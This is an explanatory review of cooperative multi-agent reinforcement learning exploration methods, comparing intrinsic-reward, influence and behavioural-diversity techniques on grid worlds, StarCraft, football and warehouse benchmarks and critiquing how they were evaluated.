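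An agent gives up very little by exploring, so it has little to gain from free-riding, even though it earns only from what it consumes. When C is 1, it needs only one step in ten to consume everything it receives, and when C is 5 it needs half its steps. The benefits of exploring are large, since each extra item per delivery is worth up to 2,000 to the team over a full episode of 5,000 steps. The difficulty is credit assignment, because one successful attempt contributes only one 2,000th of an increase that may come much later.

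All the PIMAEX agents also had an ordinary curiosity bonus based on random network distillation. Their acting policies learned from consumption and this bonus, while their message policies learned only from the PIMAEX reward. Kölle and colleagues trained three versions, each of which used only one of the three terms. In the β version, r_k contained only the teammate's novelty, not its consumption, so this version is a fairly direct test of rewarding an agent for its teammates' discoveries.

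### Explorers and consumers

Agents with neither curiosity nor messages got worse as training went on. Curiosity helped, and agents trained with any of the three PIMAEX versions earned more reward than agents with curiosity alone. The β version had the highest total reward, and its results varied much less than the others'.

Agents in the α version chose to explore most often and covered the widest range of situations within an episode. Agents with curiosity alone were the next most active, followed by those in the γ version. Pairs of PIMAEX agents explored together for about a third of each episode, but agents with curiosity alone did so almost as much. No version coordinated more than two explorers at a time.

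In the β version, agents 1 and 3 did most of the exploring, while agents 2 and 4 mostly consumed. This division of labour fits the rule that two explorers are enough to guarantee success, but it is inefficient. A production line never delivers more than five items in ten steps, so agents 2 and 4 could have explored at least half the time without consuming any less. Specialising makes more sense in Cleanup, where an agent at the river cannot collect apples.

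The reward for teammates' novelty trained only the agents' messages, so it gave the acting policies of agents 2 and 4 no direct reason to stop exploring and free-ride on agents 1 and 3. Ordinary curiosity could have given them one. Two of the five numbers each agent observes are the same for every agent: the current value of C and the progress towards its next increase. When agents 1 and 3 make progress, agents 2 and 4 also see something new and can collect a curiosity bonus without exploring. However, this applies to every version with curiosity, so it does not explain why the split appeared in the β version.

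The β version's results show that a team can earn more without exploring more. They are weaker evidence that rewarding teammates' novelty caused the improvement, because the versions differed in other ways that could have affected the agents' behaviour. The best α version used KL divergence, while the best β version used pointwise mutual information and gave the message policy about 13 times as much weight in training. Kölle and colleagues also did not test agents that could send messages but received no reward for influence, so the ability to send messages may itself account for some of the advantage over curiosity alone.

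The experiment used three seeds, small networks and a single learning algorithm, on one task with three actions. Training lasted 10 million steps, or about 2,000 episodes. Several of the message settings, including the weight of the PIMAEX reward, match the values that Jaques and colleagues found best for Cleanup, and other values might suit this task better. Each version used only one term, so it is also unknown whether the three terms work better together. Running the α and β versions with the same influence measure and training weights would better test whether a teammate's novelty adds anything to influence alone.

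## Coverage experiments: rewarding agents for exploring differently from one another

When agents can search without help, they mainly need their teammates to search somewhere else. Iqbal and Sha tested five rewards that each combine the agents' novelty scores differently, including the lowest-score reward from the first section.

### Five ways to combine novelty

Iqbal and Sha wanted every such reward to meet two conditions. The reward should not rise when a place becomes more familiar to a teammate, and it should approach zero as a place becomes fully familiar to the agent itself. The second condition is meant to stop an agent from repeatedly returning to a place only because it is new to others.

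They score a cell's novelty to an agent as 1/N^0.7, where N is the number of times that agent has visited it. Suppose agent A has visited a grid cell 100 times and agent B has never been there. The cell's novelty is 0.04 for A and, if an unvisited cell counts as 1, it is 1 for B, so the average is 0.52. The table shows the reward each agent would receive for entering the cell.

| Reward | What it pays for | A | B |
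|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The agent's own novelty | 0.04 | 1 |
| Minimum | The lowest novelty score that any agent gives the cell | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Covering | The agent's own novelty, if it is above the team's average | 0 | 1 |
| Burrowing | The agent's own novelty, if it is below the team's average | 0.04 | 0 |
| Leader-follower | Burrowing for one agent (here A), covering for the rest | 0.04 | 1 |

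The minimum reward keeps B out of areas A has explored, while the covering reward sends B into them. Burrowing rewards an agent only in places it has already visited more often than its teammates have, which makes each agent follow one region to its end before trying another.

The covering reward does not meet the condition about teammates. If a cell is equally new to both agents, its novelty is not above average for either, so B receives nothing for entering. Once A has been there 100 times, B receives a reward of 1 for entering. An agent with this reward therefore has little reason to enter cells that no agent has visited.

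### Which reward won

Iqbal and Sha tested the rewards with two to four agents that start in the central room of a grid world and look for treasures around the map. A tenth of their moves are random, and "wormholes" that open from time to time send any agent that steps on them back to the start. There are three tasks:

- In "all treasures", the team must collect every treasure, so it helps to spread out.
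- In "same treasure", every agent must reach the same one.
- In "own treasure", each agent must find the one assigned to it.

They also trained a high-level policy, or controller, which picks one of the five rewards at the start of each episode. Each agent then uses the policy it has learned for that reward. The controller picks reward j with probability proportional to exp(φ_j), and training raises φ_j when agents earn more task reward in episodes that use reward j. A bonus for varied choices stops the controller from settling on one reward too early. Every policy learns from every episode, whichever reward the controller picked, so training five sets of policies takes no more experience than training one.

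The table gives the average number of treasures found over six runs. The maximum is the number of agents.

| Task | Agents | Independent | Minimum | Covering | Burrowing | Leader-follower | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All treasures | 2 | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 1.98 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| All treasures | 3 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 0.00 | 2.06 | 0.34 | 2.23 |
| All treasures | 4 | 0.84 | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.90 | 1.17 | 2.04 |
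| Same treasure | 2 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| Same treasure | 3 | 2.66 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| Same treasure | 4 | 1.83 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 1.99 | 2.66 | 2.54 |
| Own treasure | 2 | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| Own treasure | 3 | 1.68 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 2.21 |
| Own treasure | 4 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 0.68 | 1.73 |

When the team had to collect everything, burrowing was the best fixed reward and the minimum reward came second. When all agents had to gather at one treasure, the minimum reward did badly. Suppose one agent has visited the treasure 100 times. A teammate that has never been there would get a bonus of 1 based on its own novelty, but the minimum reward cuts this to 0.04. The teammate has not yet seen the treasure, so nothing else draws it there. With three agents, the minimum reward got about one of them to the treasure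 (1.11), while leader-follower got all three there in every run. Leader-follower gives followers the largest bonuses in places the leader knows well and they do not.

Wormholes opened less often in the last two tasks, so scores can be compared within a row but not between tasks. Some differences within a row are also uncertain. With four agents and one treasure, leader-follower's score of 2.66 has a standard deviation of 2.06.

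Across 12 settings, including three in a version of the video game *Doom*, the controller had the highest average in seven. It fell furthest short of the best fixed reward when three agents had to gather, scoring 1.80 against 3.00. Iqbal and Sha suggest that such tasks require agents to commit early to one way of exploring, which the controller cannot do because it has to try them all. They tested a controller that picked rewards at random only in the two-agent search for all treasures, where it did much worse. A bonus for new combinations of positions also did much worse in the two-agent versions of all three tasks.

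Leader-follower gives identical agents unequal jobs, and *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (Fayad and Ibrahim, 2021) extends this idea. One agent gets a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of observations and actions, and its teammates get a penalty that shrinks when the combination is unfamiliar. In the four-room maze from the door experiments, this team succeeded 68% of the time after 20,000 updates, compared with 46% for EITI and 34% for EDTI. The method also includes an influence term, so it is unclear how much the unequal bonuses contributed to this result.

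### Counterfactual conditional likelihood

Visit counts do not show whether an agent's movements fit in with those of its teammates. Aydeniz and colleagues designed the counterfactual conditional likelihood reward to measure this, and it also works with continuous positions. For agent i, the program calculates it in five steps:

1. A neural network with fixed random weights, the encoder, compresses each agent's observation into a code of four numbers. Joining these codes gives one code for the whole team.
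2. The program makes a counterfactual team code, in which agent i's previous observation replaces its current one.
3. It compares both team codes with those stored in memory and finds the distance from each to its k-th nearest neighbour. The larger distance becomes the radius.
4. It counts how many of agent i's own stored codes lie within that radius of its current code (n_now) and of its previous code (n_prev).
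5. The raw score is ψ(n_now + 1) − ψ(n_prev + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

The raw score is positive if the agent's current observation has more neighbours than its previous one. Aydeniz and colleagues read this as a sign that the current observation is more likely, given what the teammates see. They say an agent earns more when its observation is consistent with the team's behaviour.

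Their algorithm does the opposite. To keep the reward positive, it applies the softplus function, ln(1 + e^x), but it first reverses the sign of the raw score. The paper's description of this step also mentions the reversal, so it is not just a misprint in one line. Three cases show the effect:

| Agent i's last step | n_now | n_prev | Raw score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a less familiar place | 2 | 8 | −1.22 | 1.48 |
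| None (it stood still) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.69 |
| To a more familiar place | 8 | 2 | 1.22 | 0.26 |

As written, the reward encourages agent i to move away from what it has already seen. Teammates affect the reward only through the radius. If they are in an unusual arrangement, the radius grows until it takes in most of agent i's stored codes from both positions, so the two counts become similar and the reward approaches 0.69 whatever agent i does. The reward is therefore closer to a bonus for an agent's own novelty than to a measure of what it adds to the team.

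### Rovers and particle worlds

Aydeniz and colleagues compared their reward with local entropy, a bonus that grows with the distance between an agent's current observation and its nearest earlier ones. Each comparison covers ten runs. In the rover worlds, the team receives its reward only at the end of an episode.

With two targets, the coupling factor (the number of rovers needed at a target at once) was 3, 4 and 5 for teams of six, eight and ten rovers, respectively. Rovers with the local entropy reward did moderately well, and those with the new reward did better in all three cases. With one target, every rover in a team of three, four, five or six had to be there at once. Rovers with the local entropy reward failed to observe the target. Maps of their paths show that they stayed clustered in the same areas and never reached it. Rovers with the new reward learned to gather at the target.

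The rovers' intrinsic reward was also tied to the task, because the program multiplied it by a target's value when a rover came within range of that target. The particle worlds had no such multiplier, so they are a better test of the intrinsic reward alone. There, three agents faced one trained opponent in three games: catching a faster prey, reaching a landmark while the opponent pushed them away, and reaching a landmark while keeping the opponent away from it. The new reward beat local entropy in all three.

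A mixed reward adds local entropy with a weight α. Agents trained with it often learned faster early in training, and it further improved results in the particle worlds. Of five weights between 0.1 and 1, 0.5 worked best where local entropy was already moderately successful. Where local entropy failed, 0.1 worked best, presumably because a larger weight adds more of an unhelpful signal.

If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, they are good evidence for that formula but not for the idea of rewarding agents for fitting in with the team. The formula and the baseline both reward an agent's own novelty, but they differ in the random encoder, the comparison with the previous step and the radius that depends on teammates. No experiment tests these differences separately or keeps the original sign. Aydeniz and colleagues also expect the estimates to get worse as teams grow. With ten rovers,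 the team code has 40 numbers, and an episode of 50 steps gives few neighbours in a space that large.

### Places, policies and contributions

Researchers use "diversity" to mean three things. Agents may visit different places, which the minimum reward and mixture entropy encourage. They may have different policies, meaning they would act differently given the same observation. Or they may make different contributions, such as one agent guarding a goal while another attacks.

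One kind of diversity does not guarantee the others. Two agents with the same policy can search different rooms because they start in different rooms. They can also have different policies and take different routes to the same place. If five rovers must observe a target together, they can all share a place and a policy even though the team needs every one of them.

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, measure differences between policies. They give two agents the same observation and calculate the Wasserstein distance between their action probabilities, which is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. If both agents always choose a definite action, this is just the distance between the two actions. Averaging over many observations gives d(i, j), the behavioural distance between agents i and j. System Neural Diversity is the average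 over all pairs:

SND = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} d(i, j)

SND stays the same when a team gains an agent that differs from the others as much as they already differ from one another, and it falls when the team gains copies of existing agents. When Bettini and colleagues trained four agents to reach assigned goals, SND fell as more of them shared a goal and approached zero when all four did. The reward was the same in every case, so a higher SND did not mean a better team on this task.

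### Setting the level of diversity

Most diversity methods, including those that researchers have tried on StarCraft, add a reward or another training objective. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead build the desired amount of diversity into the policies. Each policy is the sum of a part that all agents share and an individual part:

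π_i(o) = π_shared(o) + (SND_target / SND_now) · π_i,own(o)

Here SND_now is the measured diversity of the individual parts. If it is 0.5 and the target is 1.5, the method triples every individual part. The agents still learn only from the task reward, so they get no extra reward for being different. The scaling forces them to differ somewhere, and training determines where.

A simulated rowboat gives the clearest test, because the right level of diversity can be calculated beforehand. Four rowers, two on each side, turn the boat by pushing with a force between −1 and 1. They can see which way the boat points but not which side they are on. Rowers on opposite sides should always push as hard as possible in opposite directions, which is a distance of 2, and rowers on the same side should act alike, which is a distance of 0. Four of the six pairs are on opposite sides, so the ideal SND is 8/6,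 or 1.33. In Bettini and colleagues' experiment, teams held at 1.33 did best. Teams held at 0.5 or 2 did worse, and teams free to choose reached a similar level but took longer.

In other tasks, the researchers had to try several SND levels to find a good one. Without a constraint, two agents chasing one target settled at an SND of 0.3, and both just ran after it. When held at 0.6, they learned to cut off its escape and nearly doubled their reward. Three agents sampling an area spread out more when held at a high SND, whereas unconstrained agents sometimes returned to cells that a teammate had already sampled. Bettini and colleagues ran each setting three to five times.

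More diversity is not always better, even in a game with obvious roles. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) trained two-player soccer teams that could dribble but not kick. An SND of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. Agents with identical policies usually all chased the ball, while agents with too much freedom lost the benefit of sharing basic skills such as dribbling. Because 0.2 was the best of several levels tried, part of its advantage may be luck, so the rowboat result is more convincing.

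### When the team reward favours unlike agents

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, ask which team rewards make it worthwhile for agents to contribute differently from one another. In their model, each of N equally capable agents divides one unit of effort among M tasks. One function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the task scores into the team reward. The gain from diversity is the best reward any team can achieve minus the best reward a team can achieve if all its agents divide their effort in the same way.

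Suppose two agents must cover two goals, each goal's score is the highest effort any agent puts into it, and the team receives the lower of the two scores. If the agents split their effort equally, each goal scores 0.5 and the team scores 0.5. If each agent takes a different goal, the team scores 1, a gain of 0.5. If agents cannot split their effort, two identical agents choose the same goal and the team scores 0, so taking different goals gains 1.

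The next table gives the gain for two agents and two tasks. Numbers in brackets apply when agents cannot split their effort.

| Team reward | Task score is the lowest effort | Task score is the average effort | Task score is the highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest task score | 0 | 0 (0.5) | 0.5 (1) |
| Average task score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Highest task score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A general rule explains this pattern for agents that can split their effort. Whether diversity helps depends on whether a task's score rises or falls when the same total effort is shared less equally among the agents. If the score is the sum of squared efforts, two agents giving 0.5 each produce 0.5, while one agent giving 1 produces 1. Specialists then do better than identical agents, unless the best plan for identical agents is to put all their effort into one task. If the score is the sum of the square roots of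 the efforts, the equal split produces 1.41 and the single specialist produces 1. Diversity then gains nothing, because identical agents that each do the average of what a mixed team did would score at least as well on every task.

Amir and colleagues extend the analysis to a foraging game in which each item takes L equally skilled agents to collect. At any given step, splitting up helps only if there are at least two items and enough agents for two groups of L. The rover experiments fit this description fairly well. With two targets, every team had exactly enough rovers for two groups. Aydeniz and colleagues report the clearest advantage for their reward with one target, when rovers could not divide their labour between targets. That advantage must have come from finding the target and gathering at it.

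To test the theory, Amir and colleagues compared agents that each had their own network with agents that shared one. In a game where two agents move towards two goals, separate networks did better than a shared one by 0.21 when the team had to cover both goals. When both agents had to go to the same goal, separate networks did worse by 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.06 over nine runs. In a simpler game, eight agents each picked one of eight tasks, and the team scored only if all picked the same one. Separate networks did worse in this game by 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

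The theory predicts a gain of zero in both gathering games because agents that differ from one another could also learn to agree, though they take longer. Eight agents choosing at random all pick the same task about once in two million tries. If they share a network, any preference it develops applies to all eight at once, whereas separate networks have to develop the same preference independently. Amir and colleagues found that longer training closed the gap in the eight-agent game.

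Agents do not always need separate networks to divide labour, either. In the two-goal game, the gain disappeared as Amir and colleagues increased the range at which agents could detect each other. Agents with the same network could then see where a teammate was heading and choose the other goal.

The theory is based only on the team reward, and Amir and colleagues leave open how the rules of the environment create a need for different behaviour. For example, the door puzzle has the reward of a gathering task, which alone would imply no gain from diversity, but the agents can gather only if one first holds the door for the other.

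## Comparisons on StarCraft, football and other common benchmarks

Researchers often design a small environment around the kind of help or diversity that their method rewards, which biases comparisons in its favor. Common benchmarks reduce this bias because many groups use the same tasks. These tasks are also more complicated, so it is harder to tell why one method beats another.

### What the scores measure

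| Benchmark | What the team must do | When it earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft (SMAC) | Defeat a computer-controlled army | For damage and kills as well as for winning, except in sparse versions |
| Google Research Football | Score against computer-controlled defenders | Only at the end of an episode |
| Level-based foraging | Find food on a grid and pick it up together | When it picks up food, up to a total of 1 |
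| Multi-robot warehouse | Fetch the requested shelves | For each delivery |

On StarCraft, the main score is the win rate. In *MAVEN*, for example, Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) paused training every 100,000 steps and had the agents fight 32 battles without random exploration. If a team's true win rate is 50%, a test of 32 battles has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Training runs also differ, so researchers repeat them with different random seeds, five to ten times in most of the studies below.

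An average win rate of 50% can mean that every run wins half its battles, or that half the runs always win and the rest never do. Training also stops after a fixed number of steps, so a method that only learns faster can appear to find strategies that the others would never find.

Many exploration methods are additions to QMIX, a standard learner for teams. QMIX learns a value Q_i for each action of agent i, and a mixing network combines the agents' values into a value for the whole team. Raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, so each agent can choose its own best action without consulting the others. QPLEX is a related but more flexible method.

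### MAVEN: one plan for the whole team

Mahajan and colleagues found that QMIX's restriction can make exploration fail. In one game, two agents each choose A, B or C. They score 10.4 if both choose A, 0 if one chooses A and the other B, and 10 otherwise. QMIX tried all nine combinations equally often, yet it valued two As at 6.08 and two Cs at 11.87, so its agents chose C. QMIX cannot represent a ranking of actions that changes with the partner's action, and in this game A is the best reply to A but the worst reply to B. Trying more random actions does not fix this, and Mahajan and colleagues' analysis suggests that it can make it worse.

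MAVEN lets the team commit to a joint plan. At the start of each episode, a high-level policy picks a value for a variable z, and every agent's choices depend on z until the episode ends. For one value, the agents might learn to attack through the left corridor. Like the seeds in seed sampling, z stays fixed long enough for agents to carry out a plan, but all agents receive the same value.

The high-level policy learns from the team reward which values of z work well. A second training objective increases the mutual information between z and the team's behaviour, so that different values lead to different behaviour. With 16 possible values of z, the mutual information is at most 4 bits, and it is zero if the team's behaviour does not depend on z.

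In a ten-step version of the matrix game, MAVEN typically reached the maximum score of 13, while QMIX stayed at 10. On two StarCraft maps rated "super hard", MAVEN won far more often than QMIX and three other methods. On easier maps it did about as well as QMIX.

Mahajan and colleagues point out that the standard maps were not designed to test exploration, since the units start fighting almost immediately. So they built a map with a short and a long corridor to the enemy, and closed the short one after 5 million training steps. QMIX did not recover, whereas MAVEN soon switched to the long corridor. MAVEN's switch is better evidence of useful exploration than a higher win rate on a standard map.

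### CDS: agents that are easy to tell apart

As in the two-player soccer game, agents that share a network tend to act alike. *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CDS, which rewards the team when an agent's behaviour reveals which agent it is. Formally, CDS increases the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory, which is everything the agent sees and does in an episode.

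The CDS reward has two parts. One compares each agent's action probabilities with the average over all agents, using the KL divergence. The other compares predictions of an agent's next observation made with and without the agent's identity. CDS averages the result over agents and adds it to the team reward.

Suppose three attackers in the same situation can either pass or dribble. One passes with probability 0.8 and the other two each pass with probability 0.1, so the average probability of passing is 1/3. The first part is then 0.46 for the frequent passer and 0.15 for each of the others, or 0.25 on average. The calculation doesn't measure whether passing is a good idea, which the agents can learn only from the team reward.

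CDS also limits diversity. Each agent's value function is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and a penalty keeps the individual part small unless the agent benefits from it. In a test with four rooms of food, agents relied more on their individual parts when choosing a room and more on the shared part when searching inside it.

Over five seeds, CDS beat QMIX, QPLEX, MAVEN and a related diversity method, EOI, in three football scenarios and on four StarCraft maps rated "super hard". On two maps rated "hard", it did no better than the plain methods. The football scores are not directly comparable with those from other studies, because Li, Wang and colleagues changed two scenarios for every method so that the team lost if the ball or one of its players returned to its own half.

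CDS's gains came from combining the diversity reward with the penalty and the individual parts. Without the penalty, CDS fell to about MAVEN's level in football and QPLEX's level on the StarCraft map *corridor*. Without the individual parts, it did worse than QPLEX in football. Removing the diversity reward also lowered performance.

### EMC and COIN: curiosity and influence

EMC (2021) rewards the whole team for shared curiosity. Li, Kuang and colleagues write in *Two Heads are Better Than One* that its bonus comes from errors in predicting the agents' individual values, Q_i. EMC also stores past episodes to help agents learn from what they have found.

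Li, Kuang and colleagues proposed COIN in 2023 to combine curiosity with influence. Its curiosity bonus is the error in predicting the next state and every agent's next observation. Its influence reward resembles EITI from the door experiments. For agent i, it is

r_i,inf = Σ_{k≠i} [ β_s · log q(o_k′ | h_k, a_k, a_i) − log p(o_k′ | h_k, a_k) ]

Here o_k′ is teammate k's next observation, h_k is its history, and a_k and a_i are the two agents' actions. Prediction q uses agent i's action, and prediction p does not. With β_s = 1, an action that makes no difference would earn nothing, as in EITI.

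But COIN sets β_s to 0.5 to keep the reward positive, so the formula as written also rewards agents for their teammates' surprises, much as the mutual intrinsic reward does. Suppose teammate k sees something that had a probability of 0.1. Agent i receives 2.3 if its action made that observation certain, but still receives 1.15 if its action had no effect on it.

COIN adds the curiosity bonus to the team reward. For influence, it instead subtracts a small multiple of r_i,inf from Q_i before the mixing network combines the values. Training then raises Q_i to compensate, so influential actions become more attractive to that agent.

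Li, Kuang and colleagues tested each bonus separately on top of QMIX, averaging over ten seeds:

| Task | Influence only | Curiosity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper | Hurt | Hurt | Best |
| StarCraft, *3s5z_vs_3s6z* | Helped | Hurt | Best |
| StarCraft, *corridor* | Helped | Helped more | Best |

In football, using either the influence bonus or the curiosity bonus alone lowered the average score by nearly 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li, Kuang and colleagues suggest that the influence bonus makes agents more varied but does not encourage other useful behaviour, such as running to draw a defender away. They say the curiosity bonus did harm on the StarCraft map *3s5z_vs_3s6z* because agents do not need to see much of the map to learn the winning tactic, in which one unit lures several enemies into a corner and dies there.

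The benefit also depended on the underlying learner. In Hallway, where agents in the same group must reach a state simultaneously, COIN raised QPLEX's average win rate by 60% but hardly helped QMIX. In Aloha, ten agents send messages, with a reward of 0.1 for each success and a penalty of 10 when neighbours send at once. COIN raised both learners' average number of successful messages by nearly 20. But with every method, performance rose early and then dropped as the agents became cautious.

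COIN's comparison with other exploration methods is less informative. Li, Kuang and colleagues ran EMC without its episode memory and rebuilt EITI on QMIX, which isolates the bonuses but does not test the complete methods. They also omitted EMC from the *corridor* comparison because it needed more memory than their graphics card had.

The situation-dependent causal influence reward of Du and colleagues avoids COIN's problem with β_s because the reward is zero when an agent's action cannot affect a teammate. But they tested it only in particle worlds. In the line-forming task with three agents, it matched PMIC, an earlier method that encourages some forms of coordination and discourages others. With five agents, it did better than PMIC. It is still unclear whether measuring causation more carefully would help in StarCraft or football.

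### SMPE²: modelling what teammates see

Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration*, base exploration on what agents believe about the parts of the world they cannot see. Their method, SMPE², works in four steps:

1. A network turns agent i's current observation into a list of numbers, z_i, called its belief.
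2. A second network uses z_i to reconstruct what the teammates are observing.
3. Filters between 0 and 1 reduce the weight of details that i cannot infer or does not need. For example, an agent looking for one piece of food can ignore the position of another.
4. The agent uses z_i to choose its actions and receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar beliefs.

The bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has had a similar belief and β is the exploration weight. Kontogiannis and colleagues call this exploration adversarial. When an agent finds something new, its teammates' networks have not yet learned to reconstruct it, so their reconstruction errors increase. Training on these errors then improves the teammates' beliefs.

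The reward formula does not include the teammates' errors, so agent i receives the bonus for its own unfamiliar belief whether or not its discovery helps anyone. The bonus differs from an ordinary novelty bonus because z_i has learned to represent information about the team. This difference mattered in foraging, where counting beliefs worked better than counting observations. Without any bonus, the method failed on the tasks in that comparison.

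In the main tests, each with six seeds, SMPE² beat EOI, EMC and MASER, which picks promising past observations as subgoals and rewards agents for reaching them, on foraging and warehouse tasks. SMPE² fully solved two difficult foraging tasks, one on a grid of 81 cells and the other on a grid of 121, in which three agents with a limited view had to find and collect two pieces of food. No other method earned any reward on the larger grid. SMPE² also did best on both warehouse layouts, while EOI did well on the smaller one but failed on the larger.

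The bonus explains only part of the method's advantage. In Spread, a particle task where agents must cover landmarks without colliding, the method beat its competitors without the bonus. Better beliefs can therefore improve coordination even when they are not used to direct exploration.

SMPE² also trained much faster than the other exploration methods. On one foraging task it took 1 hour and 13 minutes, compared with about 17 hours for EOI, 25 for MASER and 30 for EMC. MAA2C, the plain method that SMPE² builds on, took 37 minutes.

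### When other researchers run the methods

Comparisons by outsiders are especially useful because the people who propose a method usually choose the tasks and settings for testing it. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest such comparison. It tested four exploration methods (EOI, MASER, EMC and CDS) on 21 tasks without opponents, using five seeds. Nobody on the team had developed any of the four, though two members later worked on SMPE².

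All four methods had done well on StarCraft, football or both. According to Jiang and colleagues, the two diversity methods differ in what should reveal an agent's identity. EOI uses the agent's current observation, while CDS uses its whole trajectory.

Each of the four extends a plain method. The table counts the tasks on which the extended version's average score was higher than, lower than or equal to the plain method's. EMC has only 19 comparisons because Papadopoulos and colleagues give no score for it in two Overcooked kitchens.

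| Method | Plain method | Higher | Lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOI | MAA2C | 3 | 17 | 1 |
| MASER | QMIX | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| EMC | QPLEX | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| CDS | QPLEX | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Some of these differences are tiny, and in many of the ties both methods scored zero. Still, only CDS came close to winning as often as it lost. Its clearest gains were in the warehouse, where it beat QPLEX on all three tasks, including one by 27.4 deliveries to 11.7. But on the largest warehouse task, CDS scored 4.1, while HAPPO, which has no exploration bonus, scored 9.7.

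The exploration methods did surprisingly badly at foraging, where rewards are rare and exploration should help. On one 8 × 8 grid, all four scored zero, while MAA2C scored 0.98, QMIX 0.94 and QPLEX 0.63. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that MASER and EMC rely too heavily on estimated values. Those estimates are poor guides to exploration when agents have hardly ever earned a reward. EOI may push agents apart when they need to pick up food together.

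Pressure Plate is the task most like the door puzzle. Agents must stand on plates to open a series of rooms for their teammates. With four agents, MASER had the best score of any method, but with six it fell far behind MAA2C and MAPPO. EMC and CDS did worse than QPLEX with both team sizes. None of the four methods rewards an agent for opening a door to a teammate, so we cannot infer from these results how EITI, MACE or COIN would do.

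Papadopoulos and colleagues used the settings that each exploration method's developers recommended for difficult tasks. They did little tuning because preliminary tests showed no significant differences. For MAA2C, MAPPO and QMIX, they used the default settings of the EPyMARL code library. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues released EPyMARL with the foraging and warehouse environments in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), so its defaults may suit the new tasks better than settings chosen for StarCraft. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the exploration methods do not transfer well with their recommended settings, but weaker evidence that they would fail after careful tuning.

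### What a win rate can hide

A team can win more battles because its units coordinate better or because each unit fights better. Researchers often look at recordings to tell the difference. On *corridor*, where six units face 24, Li, Wang and colleagues saw one CDS unit lead most of the enemies away and die while the others defeated the rest. This is a division of labour, but a recording of the final policy does not show that the diversity reward produced it. Showing that would require comparing how often teams learn the tactic with and without the reward.

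The original StarCraft maps may not require agents to respond to one another. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested policies whose only input was the number of steps that had passed, and they won a substantial share of battles on many maps. Each battle on a given map begins with the same units in the same places, so agents can do well by memorising a sequence of actions. Finding a good sequence may take exploration, but carrying it out does not require agents to watch their teammates. SMACv2 therefore varies the units and their starting positions, which makes memorised sequences much less useful.

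Unequal tuning can also make a new method look better than it is. An intrinsic reward adds at least one weight to tune that a plain method does not have. COIN's weights range from 0.0005 to 0.05 across tasks, and SMPE² uses 0.1 for foraging but 0.001 for the warehouse. Every value researchers try gives the new method another chance to do well, so a fair comparison should try a similar number of settings for the plain method.

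Algorithms trained for the same number of steps can take very different amounts of computing time. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' warehouse tests, EMC took an average of 19 days to train and MAA2C took nine hours. A researcher could have trained MAA2C about 50 times with different settings in the time needed for one EMC run.

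## Tests of reward strength: when encouragement disrupts the team

An exploration method can fail on a task because its bonus is too large. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps, and agents that head for the goal along a familiar route reach it on the last step and earn 1. Agents that stay away from the goal and collect an intrinsic reward of 0.03 per step earn 1.5. Avoiding the goal is the better policy, even though each bonus is only 3% of the goal's value. Reaching the goal is better only if the bonus is below 0.02 per step. Discounting makes the problem worse because the goal reward comes at the end, while the bonuses come throughout the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal is worth 0.61 at the start of the episode and the bonuses are worth 1.18.

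Some novelty bonuses fade, so the distraction they cause may be temporary. For example, a bonus of 0.1/√n on the nth visit to a cell falls to 0.02 by the 25th visit. On a grid of 900 cells, it takes at least 22,500 steps for the bonus to fall this far in every cell. Other bonuses, such as those that measure novelty afresh in every episode, do not fade.

### An early negative result

Delos Reyes, Son and colleagues (2022) found in *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives* that standard curiosity bonuses do not reliably help a team. In their particle world, the team earns a reward only when all agents are near their assigned landmarks at once. The agents either share one landmark or are split between two at opposite ends of the map. Each bonus is the error in predicting the next observation. The bonus was at most 1 and had a weight of 0.05, so it added at most 0.05 to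 the reward per step.

| Bonus | Same landmark, 2 agents | Same landmark, 4 agents | Two landmarks, 2 agents | Two landmarks, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Own error | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Joint error | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Lowest error of any agent | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Own plus joint error | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

With four agents, each of the three simpler bonuses did worse than no bonus in at least one scenario. But each setting had only five runs, with margins of error of up to about 0.3, so the only clear loss is the score of zero. That score fits Iqbal and Sha's finding that rewarding the lowest novelty works badly when all agents must gather in one place. The same bonus with the same weight helped when the agents had two landmarks to reach.

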